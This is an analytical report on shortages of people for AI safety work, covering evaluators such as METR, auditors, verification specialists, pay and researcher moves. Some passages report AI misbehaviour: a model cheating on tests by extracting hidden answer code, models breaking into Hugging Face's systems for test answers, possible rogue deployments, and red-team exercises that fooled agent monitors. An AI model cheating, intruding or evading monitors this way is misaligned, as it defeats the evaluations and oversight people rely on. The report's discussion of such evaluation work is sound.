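There may still be too few people repairing software. An unpaid maintainer with 500 hours of work waiting has no vacancy to advertise, so the backlog never appears in a count of job postings. Many companies use the software without paying anyone to maintain it, and each can hope that another will. Projects could measure the problem by publishing how many reports they receive, what share are real and how long each waits for a repair. If waits grew, the shortage would be one of experienced maintainers where paid posts stayed empty, and one of money where there were no paid posts.

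### People who combine these skills with AI safety

AI safety organisations need some people who understand both AI safety and either multi-agent systems or secure software. An economist may see why two pricing agents keep prices high but not know how to tell whether a language model has learned to do so. A security engineer may be used to keeping outsiders out of a system but have less experience with an AI agent that already has permission to use it and may misbehave. *AI Security Priorities* ranks rules for what agents may do as its third priority. Writing these rules takes knowledge of both multi-agent systems and security, since an action that is harmless for one agent may be dangerous when others can build on it.

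Multi-agent researchers with experience in AI safety are less rare than one might expect. Six of the 14 fellows the Cooperative AI Foundation chose in 2026 describe past or current work on AI safety or alignment, and three of them have been through MATS. One is a machine-learning student who spent four years building AI systems at Amazon and now studies what happens inside models when they collude. Another studies whether safety properties that hold for single agents still hold when agents work together. The foundation looked for commitment to multi-agent problems, so the fellows may not be typical of game theory students. They will also need several years before they can supervise others.

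Security employers have trouble finding junior candidates who know both AI agents and cybersecurity. In a Cisco survey cited by SC Media, 49 per cent of employers said that hands-on experience with AI agents was hard to find in junior candidates, and 48 per cent said the same of technical depth in cybersecurity. Newcomers can get some experience with agents quickly, because anyone can build and test them, but technical depth takes longer. Training experienced security staff who are willing to learn about AI would therefore probably fill the gap faster than teaching security to AI safety trainees from the beginning.

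### Do machine-written proofs reduce the need for verification specialists?

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software, largely because people had to write long proofs by hand. AI systems can now write many of these proofs. A separate program, called a proof checker, tests every step and normally rejects a proof that contains a mistake. This makes verification a good task for AI, because a specialist doesn't need to trust the AI or read its proof.

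The checker cannot check whether the specification describes what people want. In the bank example, an AI system could prove in seconds that the total in the two accounts never changes, but the program would still let a customer take someone else's money. A person has to notice that the specification is missing the rule that amounts must be positive. A person must also decide what the proof can assume, such as that the hardware works correctly.

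Suppose a specialist spends 1,000 hours verifying a program, 100 on the specification and 900 on the proof. If AI cuts the specialist's time on the proof to 50 hours, the total falls to 150, and employers would need 85 per cent less specialist time for the same number of projects. But verification would also be much cheaper, so more organisations would want it. If the number of projects rose about sevenfold, specialists would have as much work as before, but they would spend two-thirds of their time writing specifications, up from one-tenth.

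It is uncertain whether demand will rise that much. Most software has never had a formal specification, so demand has plenty of room to grow, and the repair backlog gives organisations a reason to prevent flaws. But a proof is of little use to a company whose programs change every week unless it can update the specification just as quickly. AI may learn to draft specifications too, though someone who knows what the program is for would still have to approve them.

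AI safety makes the specification harder to write. Gekker and colleagues describe proofs that would prevent particular dangerous actions, such as a model moving data out of a system without permission. To prove that a model's weights never leave a building, a specialist has to define "leave" in a way that covers partial copies and backups but still allows the company to serve its customers. Other goals are further out of reach, because nobody knows how to state "the model is honest" precisely enough for a proof checker.

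Making proofs easier to produce will probably reduce the number of specialists each project needs, and people who mainly write proofs have the most to lose. Those who can turn a vague safety requirement into an exact specification should become more valuable. There may be very few of them, but no public survey counts verification specialists separately, so the size of any shortage is unknown.

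## How do shortages affect the timing and quality of safety work?

An unfilled post can delay safety work or lower its quality, often depending on whether the deadline can move. Suppose an outside evaluator needs four people for six weeks to test a model properly, but has only three. If the developer waits, the test takes eight weeks. If the developer releases the model after six weeks, the three testers have to leave out a quarter of the work. Their report may still look complete, because readers see only the tests they ran.

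### How a shortage delays work

A vacancy for a specialist delays any work that needs that specialist, even when colleagues have time to spare. If only one engineer on a team can build a simulated company network for a model to attack, nobody can analyse the attacks until she has finished.

Decisions can wait too. Junior staff often need a senior colleague to approve a test design or the wording of a result, and their waiting time grows much faster than the senior's workload. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. The average time from making a request to getting an answer is then

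1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks

where *μ* is the number of decisions the senior can make in a week and *λ* is the number of requests that arrive. If she can make ten decisions a week and gets five requests, an answer takes one working day on average. At nine requests a week it takes a full week, and at nine and a half it takes two. A manager who compared her workload with her capacity would see no problem, since she can handle more requests than she gets. Real seniors answer urgent requests first, which helps, but the less urgent ones then wait even longer.

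Hiring more people can delay a late project further before it helps. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project before they can contribute much, and the people who know it best have to stop work to teach them. A bigger team also needs more coordination. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from four members to six raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from 6 to 15.

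Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification, and a small example shows when it holds. A team of four testing a model hires two more people. For four weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. After that, they work as fast as anyone else.

| Time left for the original four (invented figures) | Time left if two people join |
|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
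| 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 8.7 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 19.3 weeks |

The new recruits delay a project with five weeks left but speed up one with ten. Coordination lengthens the time they take to break even. If every pair talks for an hour a week, the larger team spends 18 more working hours a week on conversation, which is nearly half of one person's time.

Tests before a model's release often have to fit into a few weeks, so an evaluator can't wait for a developer's request before starting the slow process of hiring. METR, for example, may ask candidates for a take-home test, several interviews and a trial of about two days in its office, according to its *Careers* page. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that in spring 2026 it gave full-time jobs to some of the contractors who had been working on its infrastructure. They presumably needed less training than other new hires because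 they already knew its systems.

### How a shortage lowers quality

When senior staff supervise too many people, they miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Cutting the number of reviews also lets more errors through. Suppose a draft evaluation contains ten mistakes and each careful reviewer finds 60 per cent of those still present. One review leaves four mistakes, and a second leaves one or two. Skipping the second review might bring publication forward by a week, but the report would contain more than twice as many errors.

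Some of these errors could change the conclusion. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

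| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A team with no time to look for cheating would have got the highest figure and might have published it in good faith. Other mistakes make a model look safer than it is. If a fault in the test stops the model from finishing a task, a hurried evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

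A short-staffed team can also keep its standards but study fewer questions. This loss is the hardest to notice from outside because each report the team publishes may still be excellent.

### What METR leaves undone

Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that there was far more work to do than its 35 people could cover, according to 金融界's account of the interview. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the field were ten times larger. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help in understanding or testing AI. The account gives no figure for how many METR turned away or how long the others waited.

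When Barnes said in the interview that METR was limited by people, not money, this can have been true for only a few months. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation was still asking donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. METR's *Updates* page shows that by mid-August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay 35 people for about four years. Recruitment takes time, so an organisation that has just received so much money will have unfilled posts for a while, even in a field with plenty of candidates. If the same posts were still vacant a year later, that would be much stronger evidence of a shortage.

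METR was more positive about recruitment in its report to supporters for March to June 2026. It attributed several good hires to "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support. They included researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, one of the posts that other safety organisations find hardest to fill. This doesn't contradict Barnes, because an organisation can recruit well and still want to be several times larger. But each statement suited its audience, since donors like to hear that their money turns into staff, and some people who read about METR's vacancies might apply.

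In those four months, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed companies' own risk assessments and released its software for running evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. The shortage may have limited METR in other ways, but it has not prevented its best-known work.

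The effect of shortages may be clearer in how few people did each piece of work. In early 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. A team this small can find flaws in a monitoring system but can't show that it has found them all. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and each tester has a 30 per cent chance of finding any one of them. One tester would find about six, and five working separately would find about 17.

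### The shortage of auditors

Several American bills could create much more of this work by having independent private organisations audit AI companies. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff these organisations, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas who teaches some of these skills, told her that very few people could answer the technical questions or related questions about how companies govern themselves.

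Auditing is hard to staff because it takes expert judgement, which is also why its supporters want it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits because public documents can't settle whether a company's safeguards work. Many of the details have to stay confidential, and interpreting them takes an expert.

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits of whether AI companies keep their own promises, which Irwin considers a fairly light requirement. Even so, Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which leaves at least a year for the profession to develop.

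Massachusetts may require more under the Mass Wins Act, which legislators were still negotiating in November 2026. One section would require a yearly audit of whether each company follows its own safety practices, and an independent evaluation of its models' catastrophic risks about every four months.

How many people would this take? Suppose the law covers five developers, each needs three risk evaluations a year, and each evaluation occupies six experts for two months:

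5 developers × 3 evaluations × 6 experts × 2 months = 180 person-months, or 15 person-years

Fifteen experts are a small share of a field of 1,000 to 2,000 people, but they would be enough only if the evaluations were spread evenly over the year. If all five developers' evaluations fell due in the same two months, auditors would need 30 experts at once, and they would have no evaluations to do for half the year. The number of experts needed also rises quickly under other reasonable assumptions. Each row of this table includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

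| Assumption (invented figures) | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| Risk evaluations only, spread evenly | 15 |
| A yearly compliance audit of each developer takes four experts three months | 20 |
| A third of everyone's time goes on training, management and new methods | 30 |
| Each risk evaluation takes 12 experts instead of six | 53 |

METR has 35 staff, including people in operations and policy. Irwin reports that six of them are to get employee-like access to a company's systems. If METR placed six people at each of five developers, it would have five left for all its other work.

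Six experts may also be too few for one evaluation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Krywko, who quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also points out that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Without one, nobody can say whether the right number is six or 20, so any estimate of the shortage could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

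The small number of qualified people also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some lab staff also have desks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers this closeness the most serious objection to relying on METR. Gyges lists METR's size second, arguing that 35 people could not even record what a company with thousands of employees is doing.

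The objection about headcounts is weaker, because auditors can examine a sample of a company's work, and METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic shows that one person can find serious problems. The objection about independence is harder to answer while experts are scarce. An auditing firm with hundreds of qualified people could keep anyone with friends at a company off that company's audit and change the team every year, but a firm with a dozen would struggle to do either. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, called placing auditors alongside a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and longer placements would increase that risk.

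No AI company has yet had a statutory audit delayed by a lack of auditors, because the laws are new or still under negotiation. The shortage is a forecast by people who know the field, most of whom want audits to succeed. Some are fairly hopeful. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but didn't think the difficulty was insurmountable. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly once industry standards or government rules were clear. If he is right, the shortage exists partly because few people will train for a profession that no law yet requires.

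### Government institutes

Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors. That would shift some of the recruitment problem to public employers. Irwin writes that most Americans working on audit proposals assume officials would move too slowly and politics would interfere with staffing and funding. So far only states have passed laws that require continuing oversight, but they have smaller budgets than the federal government.

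Slow work in a government agency is hard to interpret. For example, critics of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, often complain that it takes too long and blame bureaucracy and a lack of funds, problems that more job applicants would not solve.

Staff totals also don't show whether a shortage is affecting the institutes that already work on AI. McAleese estimates that the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office have 50 FTEs each. An institute of that size could be too small for its task, or it could be fully staffed but short of computing power. To show that a shortage is holding back either of them, or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one would need to know how many approved posts are empty and which evaluations the institute declined or cut short as a result. Delays could even increase as staff numbers rise, if the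 institute's duties grew faster or its experienced people were busy training recruits.

The government of a country without such an institute may have nobody who can judge a developer's safety claims. This is a need, but it isn't a shortage in the market sense because there are no institute vacancies to fill.

### Grants that funders don't make

A lack of grantmakers delays other organisations' work as well as the funder's own. Suppose a funder receives 15 proposals worth investigating a month and has three grantmakers, who can each investigate four. The backlog grows by three a month, so after a year 36 proposals are waiting and a new applicant has to wait three months before anyone looks at theirs. In the meantime, a researcher whose last grant has run out may take a job elsewhere.

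The funder could keep up by having each grantmaker investigate five proposals a month. Grantmakers would then have a fifth less time per proposal, and might miss warning signs about a project or reject an unusual one that needed more thought. The funder could also give larger grants to organisations it already knows, which saves time but makes it harder for new ones to start.

A shortage of grantmakers can make the job market misleading, because a project waiting for its grant can't advertise posts. Suppose a funder is short of two grantmakers, each of whom would have approved enough money for ten research jobs a year. The official count would be two vacancies, while twenty researchers who might have had those jobs are looking for work. To an outsider, they would look like a surplus, and training more researchers would make that surplus larger.

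Coefficient Giving's difficulty in hiring grantmakers is better documented than most shortages, but its effect on grants is harder to establish. Some of the projects it didn't fund would have failed even with its money, and others found funding elsewhere. It would help to know how many proposals its staff wanted to investigate but had to drop for lack of time, and what happened to those projects.

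### Deadlines, access and money

Problems other than staff shortages can cause every symptom described so far. Suppose an evaluation appears ten weeks after a developer finishes a model. The evaluator spent five weeks waiting for access to the model, two waiting for an engineer to become free and three running the tests. Hiring another engineer could remove the two-week wait, while prompt access would save five weeks. Someone who knew only that the evaluation was late and that the evaluator had vacancies would probably blame the vacancies.

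METR concentrated on capabilities in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and did less on alignment. The reason it gave was not a staff shortage but that it thought capability was still the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. METR also wanted to know whether further training was teaching models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors. It explained that an ordinary test before release could not settle this, because doing so takes deep access to internal systems. More engineers with the same access would have faced the same obstacle.

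Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests miss harm the model may already have caused inside the company, as well as risks that may depend as much on the company's own monitoring as on the model. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it benefits if companies accept the argument. Still, its point about timing is hard to dispute, since adding more testers can't prevent incidents that happen before testing starts.

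Such an incident came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. A small team at METR investigated. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the team gave much of the analysis to AI systems and had doubts about the reliability of those systems' reports.

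A rough calculation suggests that more staff would have made little difference to how thorough the checks were. If the average transcript had a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. METR's entire staff would have needed a year to read them once, without looking at any file fragments. A few more investigators could usefully have checked a larger sample of the AI systems' conclusions, but they could not have replaced those systems. The computing allowance also mattered. METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on its use of AI, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and it spent about $400,000 on the analysis.

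Confidentiality can also weaken a finished report. While preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them, and a larger team would have had the same evidence removed.

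Lack of money is the easiest rival explanation to test, because an organisation's budget can change while its access and deadlines stay much the same. The $71 million that donors committed to METR comes close to such a test. If METR now fills its posts and starts the studies of model reasoning that Parikh says it has had to leave, its earlier limit was mostly money and the time needed to recruit. If the money stays unspent while suitable posts remain open at competitive pay, Barnes's explanation becomes much more convincing. For now, the only evidence for it is what she and Parikh have said. Coefficient Giving provides firmer evidence that a shortage of people can be the limit, because it had the money, advertised the posts and still hired fewer grantmakers than it wanted.

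## Does higher pay bring in more experts or only move them around?

An organisation that raises its salaries can usually fill more posts. But if the new staff come from other safety organisations, the field has no more experts than before and pays more for the ones it has. The field gains experts only when higher pay attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else, or keeps people who would have left.

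### When extra money goes into salaries

When the American government spends more on research, part of the new money raises the pay of existing scientists, because most research spending goes to salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) measured this effect using survey data on scientists' pay and concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

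Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, cites Goolsbee's estimates of how federal research spending affected pay. This spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimated that the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

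Goolsbee argues that government funding displaces some private research, because employers who receive none of the money also have to pay researchers more. The same could happen in AI safety. Suppose a university group has a fixed grant of $1 million a year, which pays five researchers $200,000 each. If a richer organisation pushes the going rate up to $250,000, the group can keep only four. The richer organisation hires the fifth and concludes that higher pay works, but the total number of researchers has not changed.

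Romer starts from the identity that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average wage. The elasticity of labour supply determines how much of a bigger budget goes to more researchers and how much to higher wages. It is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent pay rise brings in 0.5 per cent more workers.

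If *ε* is the elasticity, the number of workers is proportional to the wage raised to the power *ε*, and the total wage bill to the wage raised to the power 1 + *ε*. When employers multiply their wage budget by *g*, then

pay is multiplied by *g*^(1/(1 + *ε*)), and staff by *g*^(*ε*/(1 + *ε*))

If the budget grows by 50 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, pay rises by 31 per cent (1.5^(2/3) = 1.31) and staff by 14 per cent (1.5^(1/3) = 1.14), so most of the extra money goes into higher pay. The next table starts with a field of 100 experts who earn $300,000 each and adds $15 million a year to the $30 million that employers already spend.

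| Elasticity (invented field) | Rise in pay | Rise in staff | Cost of each extra expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | No extra experts |
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% | $1.04 million |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | $670,000 |
| 3 | 11% | 36% | $420,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, each extra expert costs about three and a half times the original salary, because employers also have to give a raise to the 100 people they already had. (An employer can avoid some of this by paying newcomers more than existing staff, but those staff may then leave.)

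The elasticity of labour supply in AI safety is unknown, and it surely differs by type of worker. Many software engineers could learn to build tests for AI models within months, so higher pay could bring in many of them. Nobody can gain five years' experience of leading safety research in one year, so the short-run elasticity for research leads is probably close to zero. It is much higher for a single employer, which can hire research leads from its rivals.

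### Why supply may not respond

Romer blamed American universities for the slow growth in the number of scientists. His assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, as an applicant would. None sent figures on what their graduates earned, even after a second request, whereas eight of ten business schools did. Students can't easily respond to higher salaries if they don't know about them. Romer also thought universities had a reason to make science degrees harder to finish, because they had staff in other departments to keep busy. In a sample of selective universities, 54 per cent of students in certain mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in similar English courses.

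Foreign students responded more strongly when places opened up. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US doctorates in natural science and engineering earned each year by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer wanted the government to increase the supply of scientists directly, with grants for universities that trained more of them and a new kind of fellowship for graduate students, instead of only giving companies money to hire scientists.

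AI safety is limited instead by supervision capacity. Employers often print salaries in their advertisements, and thousands of people already apply, so better pay for juniors would mostly attract more applicants. Higher pay would add supervision capacity mainly by keeping senior people. In the earlier supervision example, if it halved the share of seniors who leave, their number would grow by 45 per cent a year instead of 40, a modest gain that would continue each year.

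Romer considers two replies to his argument, and both are stronger in AI safety than in the cases he had in mind. One is that research money buys equipment as well as people. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending, and Romer pointed out that a government could pay for more of it directly. AI safety organisations can spend far more on computing. METR, for example, used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to investigate one incident. A bigger budget can therefore allow more research with the same number of researchers.

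The other reply is that moving people can be useful if they go to better projects. Romer noted that even strong supporters of government research grants hesitated to claim that officials chose projects better than the market did. People who fund AI safety do make a similar claim, that an engineer does more good by testing a model for dangerous abilities than by making a chatbot more popular. If they are right, a salary that attracts someone from a product team is worth paying, even though the total number of AI engineers stays the same.

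### What similar posts pay

METR and Anthropic have advertised posts that are similar enough to compare. In an undated advertisement, apparently from late 2023, METR sought an *ML Research Engineer/Scientist* to build and run tests of whether models could do AI research. It was looking for research engineers again by May 2024. In 2026 it merged several research posts into one, which it advertised as *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and, with more emphasis on running evaluations, as *Member of Technical Staff*.

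The closest job at a frontier lab is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), which involves running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models. Anthropic had advertised the same job by March 2025 and also lists it in London (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, 2026).

| Employer and post | When advertised | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
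| METR, research engineer or scientist | About late 2023 | $158,000–276,000 |
| METR, research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 |
| METR, research staff | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR, technical staff | By June 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | By March 2025 | $280,000–625,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher in London | February 2026 | £250,000–270,000 |

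Most of these figures come from copies of adverts on job boards, which can be out of date, and an advertised range doesn't show what anyone accepted. Even so, METR has clearly raised its offers, with both ends of its range up by just over 80 per cent in about two and a half years. Part of the rise may be because it was looking for more senior people. METR has also said it might pay exceptional researchers much more than its advertised range.

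The bottom of Anthropic's salary range rose by 25 per cent in a year while the top fell by a fifth. A copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) from the end of June gives a single figure of $350,000. The median for research engineers on the same job board is $300,000, based on 89 advertised salaries, so alignment posts at Anthropic seem to pay more than a typical research-engineering post. Without the same median from earlier years, though, nobody can tell whether safety pay has risen faster than pay for other machine-learning work, which would point to a shortage.

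METR can reasonably call its pay "competitive with top AI labs" if only salary is counted. But Anthropic also offered equity (shares in the company) in its 2025 advertisement, and it offers to match some of the shares that employees donate. METR has no shares to give because it is a nonprofit. It lists a pension contribution of up to 8 per cent of salary, 21 weeks of parental leave and free meals.

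Suppose a nonprofit and a company each offer someone a salary of $400,000 a year, and the company adds $1.2 million in shares, paid out over four years. The nonprofit would have to pay $700,000 a year to match the company's offer, or $1.3 million a year if the shares tripled in value. No nonprofit could plan its salaries around changes in a company's share price, and a government institute on a civil-service pay scale has even less flexibility.

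Equity can also make an employee's judgement of the company less credible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested and become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). METR doesn't offer equity, which makes recruiting harder but also makes its staff easier to believe.

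### Why researchers moved in 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the end of August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) doesn't mention pay. He argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to put too little effort into safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He would like the companies to slow down, but doubts that politicians will make them while nobody outside can see what is happening. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

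Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over the military use of AI. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, signed "turntrout", he recalls that the company and its leaders pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. He spent months trying to get the company to keep to its principles. A proposal went unanswered until Google had signed the deal he objected to, and he decided that the honest choices were to explain the change, renounce the pledge or quit.

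Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became chief scientist, and called the role his favourite job so far. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is leaving for family reasons and moving back to California, where he will start a nonprofit for alignment research. A higher salary in London would probably not have kept him.

These accounts can't show how often people move mainly for money, because someone who leaves for better pay has little reason to publish an essay about it. Coxon's account is the most convincing, since his decision cost him his shares.

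Many of the year's best-known moves were from one AI company to another. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, and part of his team at Character.AI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, and that two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. About a month later, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, saying the role was harming her health. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI.

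Such moves add nobody to the industry, and Google's experience suggests that even an enormous payment may keep someone for only a couple of years. Most of the moves involve people who make AI more capable, but the competition for them also raises the pay that safety researchers with similar skills can ask for.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

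The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

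Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reasons to limit what employees share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But the researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, the harm goes beyond the loss of three people, because an outside evaluator relies on the lab's staff to tell it what to look for.

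### Did METR add experts or take them from others?

People in AI safety have argued about whether METR's growth weakened other organisations. Beth Barnes, who runs it, wrote in an online exchange that only two or three of its staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. She said she kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

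A critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years. They had been research fellows, doctoral students in safety groups or grantmakers, and the critic thought they would probably have worked on a related project without METR. Barnes answered that most of them had never held a full-time technical safety job. METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. She conceded that some cases were debatable and toned down her original claim.

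Barnes and the critic were counting different things. Suppose METR hires ten people, of whom two had full-time technical safety jobs, five were about to look for one, and three would have worked on something else. Barnes would count two people taken from the field and eight added, while the critic would count seven taken and three added. The critic's measure is more important, because an organisation that hires a promising graduate may be taking someone another organisation would have hired a month later. It is also much harder to apply, since it depends on what people would have done otherwise.

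Both counts leave out what happens to the jobs these people didn't take. If another safety organisation had also wanted the graduate METR hired, it might hire its second choice, who would otherwise have left the field. METR's hiring would then have added someone to the field after all. This is more likely for junior posts, which have many good applicants, than for senior ones, where the second choice may already work at another safety organisation and would leave a vacancy there.

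Barnes thought Anthropic had taken far more experienced people than METR had. From memory, she named 30 technical researchers there who already had safety experience, 21 from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine from nonprofits or universities. Another participant agreed that Anthropic had greatly reduced the number of technical safety experts available to everyone else, and thought Google DeepMind had done so to a lesser extent, partly because many of its staff preferred to live in London. Others in the exchange thought founders, generalists and good communicators were more valuable than technical staff, and that METR and Apollo Research came just behind the labs in attracting people from the field.

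Barnes has an obvious interest in the answer, but the career histories she gave are specific enough to check, and they suggest that a new organisation can train people who were not yet established. But Benton, whom neither side counted, came from a lab's safety team. As METR looks for more senior staff and pays salaries close to Anthropic's, it will probably hire more of its people from existing teams.

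### Working inside a lab or outside it

The best argument for working at a lab is access to computing power and advanced models. Irving, who has worked both inside and outside AI companies, thinks some research is easiest inside one. His examples are full-scale experiments with reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) and work that needs complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. Few outsiders could afford the computing power for those experiments, and companies rarely give outsiders that much access to their models.

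A lab researcher may also have more influence over what the company does. A better safety method can go into the next model without waiting for a law or another company's permission. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped by this reasoning. They fear taking part in something harmful, but expect that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Months of effort from inside did not stop the deal Turner opposed, which is a reason not to rely on such influence. But one case can't show how often staff succeed, and companies seldom disclose that an employee persuaded them to drop a plan.

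When Irving left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a lab. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks shared habits and groupthink keep the labs' safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies, and nobody knows whether those will be enough. Independent organisations can try others. AISI, for example, began research on AI control, the study of how to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developers. No developer had such defences in place at the time, so AISI's researchers had to invent them before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to monitor their own AI agents in this way, although Irving doesn't claim that AISI's work was the cause.

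Government work offers another kind of influence. Within days of joining AISI, Irving helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. An employee of one of those companies could have known just as much, but would have had a stake in the result.

The choice also depends on who would do the job otherwise. Suppose an expert's work is worth 300 units at a lab, because of the access there, and 100 at an evaluator. If the lab's second choice would do the job 90 per cent as well, the expert adds only 30 units by joining the lab. If the evaluator's second choice would do it only 60 per cent as well, the expert adds 40 units there, so the evaluator is the better choice. But if the lab's second choice were 80 per cent as good, the expert would add 60 units at the lab, and the lab would be the better choice.

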